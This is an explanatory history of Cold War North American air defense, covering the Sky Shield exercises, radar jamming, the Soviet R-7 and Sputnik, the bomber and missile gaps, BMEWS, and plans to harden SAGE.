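Sky Shield II began on 14 October 1961 and lasted twelve hours. Popravak's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961* counts about 250 bombers and 1,800 fighters, and describes three waves of attackers up to two and a half hours apart. It gives nearly 6,000 fighter sorties, but Smithsonian magazine puts the total only 50 percent above the previous year's, or about 1,700. The press had published the larger number before the exercise, so it was probably a forecast. During the exercise, a B-52 disappeared over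 the Atlantic with its crew of eight.

The B-47s came in low, dropping chaff, metal-coated filaments that reflect radar. The B-52s flew at 35,000 to 42,000 feet, and eight British Vulcan bombers flew above them at 56,000 feet (17,000 m). An F-101 fighter found the leading Vulcan near Labrador, and the defenders claimed it as their first kill. The others in its group reached Newfoundland without interference. Later British accounts deny even that one loss. Some writers say the Vulcans got through in more than one year, but Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, quotes an air minister as saying that V-bombers, which included the Vulcan, had taken part only in October 1961. He declined to disclose the results.

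Sky Shield III, on 2 September 1962, also tested how fast controllers could clear the sky of civil aircraft. The Air Force sent up 319 small T-33 jets from unannounced places to stand in for airliners. Controllers had all of them on the ground within 49 minutes in Canada and 72 minutes in the United States, well within the warning time that the DEW Line gave most cities. NORAD wanted a fourth exercise in 1963, but SAC objected that regional exercises gave better training for less money.

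### Where the figure of one quarter comes from

General Laurence Kuter, who had succeeded Partridge at NORAD, refused to give a score. He told reporters that the bombers had presented themselves as targets so that the crews could practice, and that safety rules had distorted the results. NORAD sent a detailed report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and kept it secret until 1997, when it released most of the findings.

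Popravak writes that the defenders in Sky Shield II "successfully intercepted and defeated" about 25 percent of the attackers, but he does not name a source. The best available source is the 2002 article in Smithsonian magazine, which is based on the released results. It concludes that if the bombers had been Soviet, the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of them. The article does not tie this estimate to any one of the three exercises. Nobody fired a weapon, and a fighter that reached a real bomber might still have missed, so the share of bombers destroyed could have been lower than the share intercepted.

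Other results make the estimate believable. Nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the flights that radar detected, 40 percent later escaped tracking by changing altitude or the size or shape of the formation. If both figures apply to low-altitude flights, the defenders kept track of only about three in ten. SAGE tracked less than a third of the distance bombers flew within radar coverage.

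A real attack would have differed from the exercise in ways that make the figure's error hard to estimate. The defenders knew the date weeks ahead, and no nuclear explosions wrecked their radars or telephone lines. NORAD admitted that Soviet crews would fly lower than SAC's had. On the other hand, safety rules restricted the fighters, and Sky Shield II came before SAGE was complete. Ottawa NORAD Sector's *Narrative Report* (1961) notes that the Canadian station at Edgar, Ontario, changed from manual control to SAGE on 16 October, two days too late for the exercise.

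### Low flight, jamming, chaff and decoys

A low-flying bomber could escape tracking even after it came over the radar horizon. Attaway and colleagues assumed that the Nike tracking radar could not follow a target less than 15 mils, or just under one degree, above the horizon. A bomber flying at 150 m rises above that angle only in the last 10 km, which it covers in 46 seconds at 800 km/h. Many American cities lie in valleys, where nearby hills could add another ten mils and reduce the time to 28 seconds.

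Jamming works at any altitude. The jammer transmits noise on the radar's frequency, and it has an advantage because the noise travels only one way. A radar pulse has to reach the bomber and return, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the jamming weakens with the square. As the bomber approaches, the echo therefore grows faster than the noise and eventually exceeds it. Engineers call the distance at which this happens the burn-through range:

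burn-through range ∝ √(radar power ÷ jamming power at the radar's frequency)

Doubling a radar's burn-through range, the greatest distance at which it can detect a bomber through jamming, takes four times the radar power. In a secret 1963 study of countermeasures, NORAD estimated that each Soviet heavy bomber could transmit a total of 9,000 watts of jamming across the frequencies of all the defenders' radars. Divided equally among NORAD's ten main frequency bands, this would be 900 watts per band. One of the bands used by SAGE search radars was 150 megahertz wide, so jamming the whole band (barrage jamming) would put 6 watts into each megahertz. A crew that knew the radar's exact frequency could put all 900 watts into a single megahertz (spot jamming). This jamming would be 150 times as strong at the radar's frequency and would cut a burn-through range of 120 km to about 10 km.

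Radars counter spot jamming by changing frequency. In 1955 the defenders had a slight lead, because some radars could switch among five frequencies faster than an airborne operator could retune a mechanical jammer. A new electronic tube, the carcinotron, threatened that lead. A voltage controlled its frequency, so it could sweep across a band millions of times a second and jam all of it at high power, and a radar could not escape by changing frequency within the band.

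Chaff, a cheaper way to jam radar, consists of filaments about half as long as the radar's wavelength. Each filament reflects strongly, and a bomber can drop huge numbers of them. The cloud soon drifts at the speed of the wind, so circuits that reject slow-moving echoes can remove much of it. NORAD had prepared for more advanced jamming, however, and in the Sky Shield exercises chaff disrupted SAGE so badly that crews had to track by hand. They could not make out the attackers until the bombers were well past their weapon release points.

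Decoys make defenders waste weapons. In a hypothetical attack that Attaway and colleagues described in 1960, 389 winged missiles with 5-megaton warheads reached American defenses together with 2,052 decoys, so about one object in six carried a warhead. The defenders destroyed 70 percent of the missiles, but the rest did 32 percent damage to war industry.

### What NORAD found and proposed

NORAD knew about the jamming problem well before Sky Shield. In October 1956 and January 1957, SAC bombers with new jammers and chaff flew through all three air defense regions. According to NORAD, they completely jammed radars and almost eliminated interceptions directed from the ground. At the time, Lincoln Laboratory was reporting an interception rate of nearly 100 percent in trials on Cape Cod. Both results could be true, because the laboratory was testing whether a computer could direct fighters when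 it had good radar data, and SAC's jammers and chaff had kept the radars from providing it.

A series of tests called Deep River showed the same contrast under better-controlled conditions in 1961 and 1962. SAC flew twelve missions of 30 to 40 aircraft at high altitude against a region equipped with SAGE. Without jamming, SAGE's surveillance was practically 100 percent effective. Moderate jamming and chaff impaired it slightly, and carcinotron barrage jamming impaired it seriously. Maneuvers by the bombers made the results worse. Chaff did less harm than in Sky Shield, perhaps because the raids were smaller and none of the bombers flew low.

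The study describes several remedies for jamming. New radars would operate on widely separated frequencies and change them quickly, so that no bomber could easily jam them all. Kits for older radars included a circuit that subtracted jamming entering the antenna from the side. The Nike-Hercules batteries were to get a radar of 6 to 7.5 megawatts to burn through the jamming, and fighters received equipment to home in on the jammer.

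NORAD also wanted stations that could locate bombers from the bombers' jamming signals. If two stations each measure the direction of a jammer, the jammer is where the two lines cross. But with 20 jammers, the 20 lines from each station can cross at up to 400 points, of which 380 are false. Air Defense Command asked for such a system in 1956, and in 1961 officials were still arguing over which design to buy.

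Trials in late 1958 showed that modified radars could cope much better, but money came slowly and the early kits had faults. By the end of 1962 the Air Force had installed 20 of the 56 new search radars still in the program and modified 25 of 135 height-finders. It had installed none of the 124 improved gap-fillers. The Defense Department also blocked a $23 million antenna program to protect the radio link that guided the fighters. Air Defense Command objected that it made little sense to protect the radars and leave the link exposed.

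Training was another weakness. SAC had designed its jammers to work against Soviet radars, so they covered NORAD's frequencies poorly, and the exercises may have understated what an attacker with jammers built to work against NORAD's radars could do. SAC could also spare few flying hours for training, and live training almost stopped for much of 1958 after a bomber and a fighter collided. In March 1959 Partridge warned that, with the training then available, the defenses would achieve no more than half their potential in an emergency. NORAD later asked for its squadrons to have 788 jamming pods, which any of its aircraft could carry, but the Air Force expected to buy only 131 in fiscal 1963.

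### How many bombers would get through

NORAD estimated that the Soviet Union could send about 200 bombers over North America on two-way missions. The table shows how many of those bombers would survive at different rates of attrition, the share the defenders shoot down. It also shows how many bombers the attacker must send at each target to have at least a 90 percent chance that one arrives, assuming each bomber's fate is independent of the others'.

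| Attrition | Bombers that get through | Bombers needed per target | Targets covered by 200 bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 | 2 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 4 | 50 |
| 90% | 20 | 22 | 9 |

The last column shows why a defense that lets some bombers through could still be worth having. An attacker who expects to lose 90 percent of his bombers can count on destroying only a few targets, and he might decide not to attack. If he expects to lose 25 percent, roughly the best that the Sky Shield estimate allows, he hardly has to change his plans.

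Even 20 surviving bombers would have caused a catastrophe. A one-megaton bomb exploded high in the air would wreck most houses within about 7 km, an area roughly the size of Washington, D.C. Twenty bombers could do this to 20 cities, or more if each carried several bombs. Attaway and colleagues estimated that an attack destroying about 28 percent of the value of American metropolitan areas would kill more than 10 million people unless the cities had deep shelters or evacuated in time. In two of the three attacks used for that estimate, the defenders shot down about 70 percent of the attackers.

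High attrition was also hard to achieve because the defenders had to detect, track, reach and destroy each bomber. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, they would shoot down only 66 percent, and 69 of the 200 would get through. To shoot down 90 percent, they would have to succeed more than 97 percent of the time at each step. Successive layers of weapons could make up for this. If fighters, BOMARC and Nike each stopped half of the bombers that reached them, 25 would get through. But that calculation assumes the layers were independent. They all depended on radar, so a bomber that flew low or jammed well could weaken all three at once.

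### How SAC changed its own tactics

SAC also learned from the exercises. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, argues that SAC was still using high-altitude formations from the Second World War, despite growing evidence that Soviet air defenses could defeat them. The exercises against NORAD exposed this weakness. SAC then switched to single bombers flying at low altitude, adopted passive radar jamming, modified the structure of its existing aircraft, and gave up planned high-altitude bombers. Johnson concludes that these changes made SAC's bombers more likely to survive.

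Sky Shield was probably not the only reason SAC's bombers began flying low. Part of the force already flew low in the first exercise, before anyone could study the results. But crews continued to practice against real defenses between the big exercises, which would have helped them refine the new methods. In November 1961 alone, Nike crews tracked and scored about 5,600 simulated bombing runs, and that year NORAD and SAC added a permanent program of low-level runs.

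By December 1966 American officials generally expected about 85 percent of SAC's bombers to get through Soviet defenses, according to a draft memorandum by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reproduced in *Chances of US bombers penetrating Soviet defenses in the 1960's*, an online forum discussion. SAC had been able to practice against a modern air defense system and learn afterward which bombers the system had missed. Soviet crews could practice the same way against their own country's defenses, but not against NORAD's.

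## The arrival of the intercontinental missile, 1953 to 1961

While SAC's crews practiced against NORAD, the Soviet Union was deploying a missile that none of NORAD's weapons could stop. Soviet engineers had begun work on the missile before the United States approved either SAGE or the DEW Line.

### The R-7

The Soviet missile program grew out of the German V-2, which had a range of about 300 km. Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program* traces it to a government resolution of May 1946, which set up the first research institutes and had them start by copying German designs. By December 1950 the government wanted to know whether a missile could carry a one- to ten-ton warhead 5,000 to 10,000 km, according to Missilery.info's *Intercontinental ballistic missile R-7 (8K71) / R-7A (8K74)*.

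Stalin turned these studies into a project on 13 February 1953, three weeks before he died. His decree, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On the Plan of Scientific-Research Work on Long-Range Missiles in 1953-1955* (1953), called for a two-stage ballistic missile that could carry three tons over 8,000 km, far enough to reach New York or Chicago from northern Russia. The maximum error was to be 15 km, with about half the missiles landing no more than 3.75 km too long or too short. That was accurate enough for attacking a city, since a one-megaton explosion would wreck houses 7 km away. The decree put Sergei Korolev in charge of the design, with flight tests planned for 1955. It also ordered research on a cruise missile with the same range, so the government had not yet settled on a ballistic missile.

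Korolev's team then had to enlarge the missile because the planned thermonuclear warhead weighed about 5.5 tons. The government formally ordered the larger missile, the R-7, on 20 May 1954, according to NASA's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. Within days Korolev proposed a satellite, and in August 1955 a government commission agreed to let him launch one with the R-7. NASA's *Announcement of first artificial satellite* reports that missile specialists objected because they feared the satellite would delay the weapon.

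Flight tests of the Soviet R-7 missile began two years late. In February and March 1957 engineers fired the whole missile, a central rocket with four others strapped around it, on a test stand. The engines produced 398 tons of thrust. In April, *Memorandum from V. M. Riabikov and S. P. Korolev* (1957) informed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the new test range in Kazakhstan was ready and that 450 specialists had left for it. On 15 May the first R-7 flew well for 70 seconds and then veered off course.

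The Soviet R-7 missile reached its target area on its fourth launch, on 21 August 1957, according to the Presidential Library's *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*. The U.S. Air Force had taken over the DEW Line eight days earlier. The R-7 was not yet a usable weapon, since its dummy warhead broke up on the way down, and the Soviet armed forces did not adopt it until 20 January 1960.

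### Sputnik

The Soviet press announced the August flight within a week, but it made far less of an impression than the R-7's two satellite launches that autumn. On 4 October 1957 an R-7 put Sputnik, an 84 kg sphere, into orbit, and a month later another launched a much heavier satellite. Staying in low orbit requires a speed of nearly 8 km per second, slightly more than a warhead needs to travel between continents. Anyone who could hear Sputnik's radio signal therefore had evidence of a Soviet rocket powerful enough to reach the United States.

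President Eisenhower took the news calmly. According to Schaffel, Eisenhower knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests from radar and the U-2 spy plane, and did not think the Soviets could yet mount a missile attack. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, cite his aide Andrew Goodpaster, who recalled that Soviet missiles had been on Eisenhower's mind for three or four years. Many scientists, journalists and officials were much more alarmed. American intelligence agencies quickly prepared a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), and approved its conclusions on 10 December.

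### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States, and later that it would have more ICBMs. Neither the bomber gap nor the missile gap existed. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, reconstructed the Soviet force year by year. The ICBM figures below follow from their totals for all Soviet strategic warheads, since each early missile carried one warhead.

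| End of year | Soviet heavy bombers | Soviet ICBMs | American forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 40 | 0 | |
| 1957 | 53 | 0 | |
| 1958 | 85 | 0 | |
| 1959 | 105 | 0 | |
| 1960 | 121 | 2 | As many as 700 to 800 bombers |
| 1961 | 133 | 10 | 50 to 200 ICBMs by the middle of the year |
| 1962 | 138 | 36 | |

The fear of a bomber gap began with the M-4, a Soviet jet bomber that NATO called the Bison. Western observers counted 28 of them at a Moscow air display in 1955. By the usual account, the Soviet air force had only 18 and flew some of them past twice. American analysts then assumed that Soviet factories would build as many bombers as they could by 1960, which led to a forecast about six times too high.

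U.S. intelligence agencies also overestimated Soviet missile numbers, by more than they had overestimated bombers. An estimate from early 1960, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the number of Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 at 140 to 200. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) reports that in 1960 CIA had forecast 150 missiles, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. Forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700, but the Soviet Union had only about 100 at the end of that year.

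In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. They cited new information, much of which came from reconnaissance satellites that could photograph the places where launchers were expected. The revised estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was close to the truth. The Soviets had built very few R-7 launchers because each needed a huge fixed site and the missile took hours to fuel, and they preferred to wait for a better one.

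Based on the squadrons Norris and Cochran list, the United States had about 200 ICBMs in service at the end of 1962, between five and six times as many as the Soviet Union. At the end of 1960, SAC's bombers could carry about 3,080 nuclear weapons, compared with about 350 for Soviet heavy bombers.

### Why bomber defenses could not stop a missile

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to its target like a thrown stone. If we ignore the air and the time under power, the lowest speed that will carry it a distance d over the ground is

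speed = √(2gR × s ÷ (1 + s)), where s = sin(d ÷ 2R)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, R is the Earth's radius, and the angle d ÷ 2R is in radians. For 10,000 km the speed is 7.2 km per second, or about 26,000 km/h, more than thirty times that of a jet bomber. The warhead rises to about 1,300 km and lands after 32 minutes. Schaffel gives 33 to 46 minutes for a Soviet missile to reach the United States, and the longer times would fit a higher arc.

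On such a path a warhead aimed at New York would cross the DEW Line at an altitude of nearly 1,100 km. The line's main radars could detect aircraft only up to about 21 km. Even if they had detected the warhead, New York would have had nine minutes of warning, compared with almost four hours for a bomber.

The weapons farther south were no better suited to the task. Nike-Hercules had the highest reach, about 45 km. A warhead descending at 22 degrees would travel about 118 km after falling below that height, which would take 16 seconds at 7.2 km per second and somewhat longer as the air slowed it. Fighters could not fly half as high, so they would have had even less time. SAGE needed several seconds just to turn radar reports into steering commands.

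### Early research on missile defense

The American military had studied missile defense since the end of the Second World War. In January 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force the following year, looked for ways to stop missiles that flew at up to 8,000 km/h and as high as 160 km. By December its guided missiles staff had concluded that there was "absolutely no materiel available today" that could do so. The staff consulted scientists at the University of Michigan, who saw almost no chance of a defense in the near future. In April 1947 it reported that scientists as a whole had "thrown up their hands". The Air Force did little more for six years, because it needed a defense against bombers first.

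In July 1953 intelligence reports suggested that the Soviet program was moving faster than expected, and the Air Force asked Lincoln Laboratory to look at the problem again. Three groups of companies then carried out the WIZARD 3 studies. They agreed with Michigan that existing technology could not intercept an ICBM, but showed that it could detect one. Their work led to a radar with a range of about 4,800 km, whose computers could calculate a missile's path. Such a radar on a hill near Cambridge, Massachusetts, could detect missiles launched in Florida.

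The Army was more hopeful. General Mickelsen, who had argued with the Air Force over control of the Nike batteries, claimed in mid-1956 that Nike would be effective against the ICBM "when it materializes". That November the Army began developing Nike Zeus, a missile designed to destroy warheads. Defense Secretary Wilson assigned the defense of particular places to the Army and the rest to the Air Force, in an order that Schaffel calls vague. In January 1958 Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, told the Air Force to concentrate on radars and communications.

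Richard Horner, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that no active missile defense, including Nike Zeus, was likely to work and that offensive missiles were a better use of the money. The Air Force had an interest in that conclusion, since it owned the offensive ICBMs and the Army owned Nike Zeus. But Horner's view had a sound physical basis. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so an attacker can surround each warhead with cheap decoys. Air resistance separates the decoys from the warhead only in the last minute or so, which leaves the defender little time to fire.

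### Warnings before Sputnik

Even if the defenders could not stop a missile, warning of one might still give SAC's bombers time to take off. On 10 June 1955 the Air Force issued a formal requirement for three northern radar stations to detect missiles coming over the pole. It calculated that fighters and bombers needed at least fifteen minutes to get into the air. The fighters would then be ready for bombers that arrived after the missiles had struck. Schaffel found that the requirement aroused little interest in the Defense Department.

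In 1956 the U.S. Continental Air Defense Command warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Soviet missiles and satellites posed a threat "which cannot be countered by the existing air defense system". It wanted a vast improvement "in an extremely short time" and began to assign responsibilities without waiting for a reply. Funding was being cut for nearly every part of the air defense program at the time, so the Joint Chiefs would have had to pay for missile radars out of a shrinking budget.

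Within weeks of Sputnik, the Air Force resubmitted its 1955 plan almost unchanged. This time, with new evidence of the missile threat, the Defense Department and Congress approved it quickly. In January 1958 the United States announced that it would build the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The Air Force had resisted the DEW Line when scientists proposed it in 1952, but by 1957 it regarded early warning as the main purpose of air defense and did not object to BMEWS.

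The delay of about two and a half years between the two proposals probably did little harm. The first BMEWS station took less than three years to build. If work had started in mid-1955 and gone equally fast, the station would have opened in the spring of 1958, almost two years before the R-7 entered service. It actually opened in late 1960, when the Soviet Union had two ICBMs. If the American forecasts had been right, the same delay might have left SAC exposed to dozens of missiles without warning.

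### BMEWS and the fifteen minutes

Missiles flew too high for the defenders' weapons to reach, but their height also made them visible from far away. A ground radar can detect a bomber flying at 12 km only out to about 470 km, while an object 1,000 km up is above the horizon for a radar 3,700 km away. Wainstein and colleagues give BMEWS a range of about 4,800 km, sixteen times that of a DEW Line search radar. But because an echo fades with the fourth power of distance, the same object would return a signal about 65,000 times weaker at that range, and a warhead is much smaller than a bomber. The engineers therefore used very powerful transmitters and antennas about 50 m high and 120 m long.

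Each of these fixed antennas produced two thin, fan-shaped beams, one above the other, that swept from side to side. A rising missile passed through the lower beam and then the upper one. Once a missile's engines stop, only gravity shapes its path until it reenters the atmosphere, so a computer could use the two positions and the time between them to estimate where and when the warhead would land. Separate dish antennas tracked selected objects more precisely.

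The stations were at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in northern England. Wainstein and colleagues date the opening of Thule to September 1960 and Schaffel to 31 December. Clear opened in June 1961. Fylingdales, which also watched for shorter-range missiles aimed at Britain, followed in September 1963 or January 1964. Together they were expected to give NORAD and SAC a minimum of nearly fifteen minutes of warning and a rough count of the warheads.

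Fifteen minutes became the standard for SAC's ground alert, and in the early 1960s SAC kept half of its B-52s ready to take off within that time. At normal readiness it could launch 14 percent of the alert aircraft within eight minutes, and at a much higher level of readiness it could launch 43 percent. Most of the alert force therefore needed the second half of the fifteen-minute warning to take off, and any delay in passing on the warning would have meant losing many aircraft.

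SAC could also act on a warning that might be false, because bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled. On 5 October 1960, while Thule was still on trial, its radar picked up the rising moon and produced a false alarm. An echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds to return. The radar had sent out many more pulses by then, so the echo could look like one from a much nearer object. The following January, NORAD approved changing the radar's frequency every two seconds so that a late echo would arrive on the wrong frequency.

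BMEWS watched only the northern approaches. Wainstein and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid it with missiles that flew very low, took a longer route or were fired from submarines. Submarine launches were already possible. Norris and Cochran count 30 Soviet submarine missiles at the end of 1960 and 69 two years later, more than the number of Soviet ICBMs in both years, although the submarines had to come close to the coast to fire them.

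### Why the Soviet Union chose missiles

The dates suggest that the Soviet Union did not turn to missiles because American defenses had made bombers too risky. Stalin signed his missile decree eleven months before the National Security Council ordered SAGE into service and a year before Eisenhower approved the DEW Line. The studies behind the decree began in 1950, when the American defense, by its own commanders' account, would have stopped at most three bombers in ten. Truman ordered a warning line six weeks before the decree, but by then the Soviet studies were already two years old.

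Soviet leaders had other reasons to want missiles. According to a possibly apocryphal account, Stalin told his weapons designers in July 1949 to hurry because Churchill and Truman were threatening the country with atomic war. American bombers could use bases around the edges of the Soviet Union, but Soviet bombers had no comparable bases near the United States, and a missile needed neither a forward base nor a return flight. Soviet planners also wanted missiles for closer targets. In a letter of November 1953 that Siddiqi introduces, Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, proposed putting an atomic warhead on the R-5, a missile for targets in Europe, the Middle East and Japan, all outside the area that SAGE and the DEW Line protected.

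According to a RAND analysis that Schaffel reports, the Soviet Union spent less than 2 percent of its military budget on intercontinental weapons in the first half of the 1950s, giving priority to Europe and its own air defense. By 1961 the share had risen to 12 or 13 percent, with most of the growth going to missiles. SAGE can hardly have made the Soviets give up a large bomber program, because they had never had one.

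American defenses may still have helped keep the bomber force small. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the M-4 could reach the United States but could not get back, and that he doubted it could fly through dense antiaircraft fire. In 1957 he called the manned bomber obsolete. The Soviet heavy bomber force more than doubled between 1956 and 1959 but grew by only a third in the next three years. SAGE was opening in those years, but it was also becoming clear that the R-7 worked, so the figures don't show how much each slowed the growth. The Soviet Union would probably have built ICBMs whatever the United States did about bombers, and might have bought somewhat more bombers without American air defenses to face.

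### The bombers that remained

Bombers were still the largest part of the Soviet intercontinental force after the R-7 arrived. Norris and Cochran count 138 heavy bombers with about 390 weapons at the end of 1962, against 36 ICBMs. Schaffel puts the bomber force at about 200 aircraft, probably because Norris and Cochran leave out those used for training or under maintenance. General Kuter expected about that many bombers to remain a threat until at least 1970, probably in attacks that followed missile strikes.

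A combined attack by missiles and bombers was worse for the defenders than an attack by either alone. Early missiles were too inaccurate to destroy every important target, but they might destroy the lightly built SAGE centers and fighter bases, and the bombers could then attack what was left. Defense Secretary McNamara later pointed out that the DEW Line would add little warning in such an attack, because missiles would explode hours before the first bomber arrived. This was true only if the missiles came first. If the United States had shut the line down, the Soviets could have opened with bombers alone, and BMEWS would not have detected them.

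### Lead times and useful periods

The lead time of a system is the time from the decision to build it until it works. The R-7 took about as long as the defenses it outflanked:

| System | Decision | First result | Lead time | Completion | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEW Line | February 1954 | Main line handed over, August 1957 | 3.5 years | Greenland stations, August 1961 | 7.5 years |
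| SAGE | January 1954 | First sector, June 1958 | 4.4 years | Last direction center, December 1961 | 7.9 years |
| R-7 | February 1953 | Full-range flight, August 1957 | 4.5 years | Entry into service, January 1960 | 6.9 years |
| BMEWS | January 1958 | Thule, late 1960 | 2.7 to 3 years | Fylingdales, September 1963 or January 1964 | 5.7 to 6 years |

The R-7 made its first full-range flight only 3.3 years after the formal order of May 1954 and entered service 5.7 years after the order. BMEWS was the quickest to produce a first result, partly because the WIZARD project had already done much of the research and because nobody disputed the decision.

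A defense is useful from the date it is complete until the date the threat changes. If the threat changes first, the defense has come too late. Both dates are open to interpretation. The threat might have changed when the R-7 first flew its full range, when it entered service, or at the end of 1962, when the Soviet Union had 36 ICBMs, enough in principle to aim one at each of the 24 SAGE direction and combat centers.

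| Defense and date complete | R-7 flies, August 1957 | R-7 in service, January 1960 | 36 ICBMs, end of 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEW Line, main part, August 1957 | 8 days | 2.4 years | 5.4 years |
| DEW Line with extensions, August 1961 | −3.9 years | −1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| SAGE, first sector, June 1958 | −0.8 years | 1.6 years | 4.5 years |
| SAGE, last center, December 1961 | −4.3 years | −1.9 years | 1.0 year |

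The eight days are the least meaningful figure in the table, because a missile whose warhead burns up is not a usable weapon. January 1960 is a better date for judging the planning, and it is almost exactly when RAND and General Bull's committee had said in 1953 that missiles might arrive. But two ICBMs could not have destroyed the air defense system, so the end of 1962 is a better date for judging how well the country was actually protected.

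The main DEW Line could detect bombers in August 1957, but its messages did not reach Colorado reliably until the end of 1958, only about a year before the Soviet R-7 missile entered service. SAGE sectors opened at a fairly even rate, so the average sector began work around March 1960, two months after the R-7 entered service.

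## Hardening plans, cancellations and closures, 1958 to 1969

Soviet missiles could destroy SAGE as well as fly past it. Its direction centers were large, conspicuous concrete blockhouses, and Schaffel reports that they could withstand an overpressure of only 5 psi, about enough to wreck a house. By the early 1960s the Air Force feared that missiles would knock out all or part of SAGE before the first bomber reached the DEW Line. Fighters might take off in time, but nobody could direct them against the bombers that followed.

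### Why the centers were exposed

SAGE's planners had considered underground centers and communications but gave them up as too costly. They relied instead on having many direction centers, so that if an attack destroyed one, its neighbors would take over its sector. That might have worked with the 46 centers in the first plan, but budget cuts left only 21, most of them near the edges of the country.

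The direction centers' locations made them even more vulnerable. Eight were on or near SAC bomber bases or missile sites, and three others shared a base with a combat center. Schaffel thinks a first strike would more than likely have destroyed all eleven, or 52 percent of the direction centers. Hitting the eight near SAC would have required no extra missiles, because the Soviets would have aimed at SAC anyway. Thirteen more missiles, one for each remaining site, would have covered the rest of the network, including all three combat centers, and the Soviet Union had 36 by the end of 1962.

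A stronger building can survive a closer explosion. For a bomb of W megatons exploding on the ground, a standard formula gives the overpressure at a distance of R kilometres as roughly

overpressure in psi = 93 × W/R³ + 32 × √(W/R³)

The table below applies the formula to three levels of hardness. The last column shows how many 5-megaton missiles an attacker would need for a 90 percent chance of destroying the building. This assumes that every missile works and is as accurate as Stalin's 1953 decree required, with half landing no more than 3.75 km short of or past the target. It also assumes that sideways errors are just as large.

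| Hardness | Destroyed within, 1 megaton | Destroyed within, 5 megatons | Missiles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 psi (SAGE direction center) | 4.2 km | 7.2 km | 3 |
| 100 psi | 1.1 km | 1.9 km | 41 |
| 200 psi | 0.8 km | 1.4 km | 70 |

Against a 5 psi building, the attacker would do better to explode the warhead high in the air. That would extend the damage to about 12 km and give a single missile about a 90 percent chance of success. Hardening could therefore have protected SAGE well against early missiles, but only while they were inaccurate. If Soviet engineers cut the missiles' errors to a quarter of their original size, three missiles would be enough for a 100 psi building and five for a 200 psi building.

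### The Super Combat Centers

In the spring of 1958 IBM announced a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. It was much smaller than the AN/FSQ-7, and IBM said it would be seven times as fast, which made underground centers look practical. According to McMullen's *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*, Air Defense Command was cautious at first. In May its vice commander, Lieutenant General Roy Lynn, said the command still wanted small groups of radar stations to have their own computers, so that they could keep fighting locally if SAGE failed.

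By November the command had nevertheless drawn up a plan for ten Super Combat Centers, nine in the United States and one in Canada. They would lie 90 to 150 m underground, and each would supervise an area about 1,600 km across. Unlike an ordinary combat center, a Super Combat Center could control weapons, so it could take over from any or all of its direction centers. The planners wanted the centers to withstand blast pressure of at least 100 psi and raised this to 200 psi the following June. They expected SAGE to cost $2.467 billion through fiscal 1964 with the new centers, 12 percent more than the $2.195 billion it would cost without them.

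The Air Force approved the idea in February 1959, but the Army's engineers could not promise to finish the buildings on time. The November plan had set April 1963 for completion. On 19 June 1959, Air Defense Command published a revised plan that moved completion back fifteen months, to July 1964, and required all ten centers to open within eleven months of one another. On the same day, the Defense Department published its own plan, which had only seven Super Combat Centers.

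### The Master Air Defense Plan

The Defense Department wrote its plan because Congress had lost patience with the cost of air defense. *The Aerospace Defense Command and Antibomber Defense 1946-1972* (McMullen, 1973) traces the crisis to the rivalry between the Air Force's BOMARC missile and the Army's Nike. Congress thought it was paying twice for the same job, although BOMARC defended a wide area and Nike a single place. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy admitted he had been unable to decide how to divide the money and invited Congress to "hold our feet to the fire". A Senate committee then recommended spending nothing more on Nike, while a House group recommended the same for BOMARC.

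The Senate committee told the department to produce a master plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could not agree on one, so civilians in McElroy's office wrote it. They kept both missiles but reduced BOMARC from 31 squadrons to 18. They expected to save $1.3 billion on SAGE, mainly by building a simpler version in the central and south-central states. They also removed funding for more gap-fillers and for radars that could change frequency to escape jamming. This was a poor place to save, because the defenses had already performed badly in exercises against jamming and low-flying bombers.

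In September the Air Force canceled the F-108, a fighter designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. General Thomas White, the chief of staff, explained that the service could afford to develop only one aircraft that fast, and he chose the B-70 bomber. He said he had never lost more sleep over a problem.

### Canada's Arrow

Canada had already canceled a fighter of its own, the Avro CF-105 Arrow. The Arrow first flew in 1958, and Schaffel writes that it seemed better than any other American or Canadian interceptor in speed, rate of climb and weapons. Prime Minister Diefenbaker's government ended the program in February 1959, arguing that the ICBM had become the main danger and that Canada no longer needed such an aircraft. Workers cut up the completed Arrows for scrap.

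Canada also had financial reasons to cancel the Arrow. Its air staff had insisted on the most advanced radar and air-to-air missiles, which drove up the price, and the American orders Canada had counted on never came. Lester Pearson, a former foreign minister, had predicted in 1957 that they would not. He recalled that Washington had refused to buy the Arrow's predecessor, while admitting it was the best all-weather fighter on the continent, because American manufacturers would not tolerate the competition. Schaffel adds that the United States was cutting its own fighter programs and had canceled the F-108, but the F-108 was canceled seven months after the Arrow, so its cancellation cannot explain Canada's decision.

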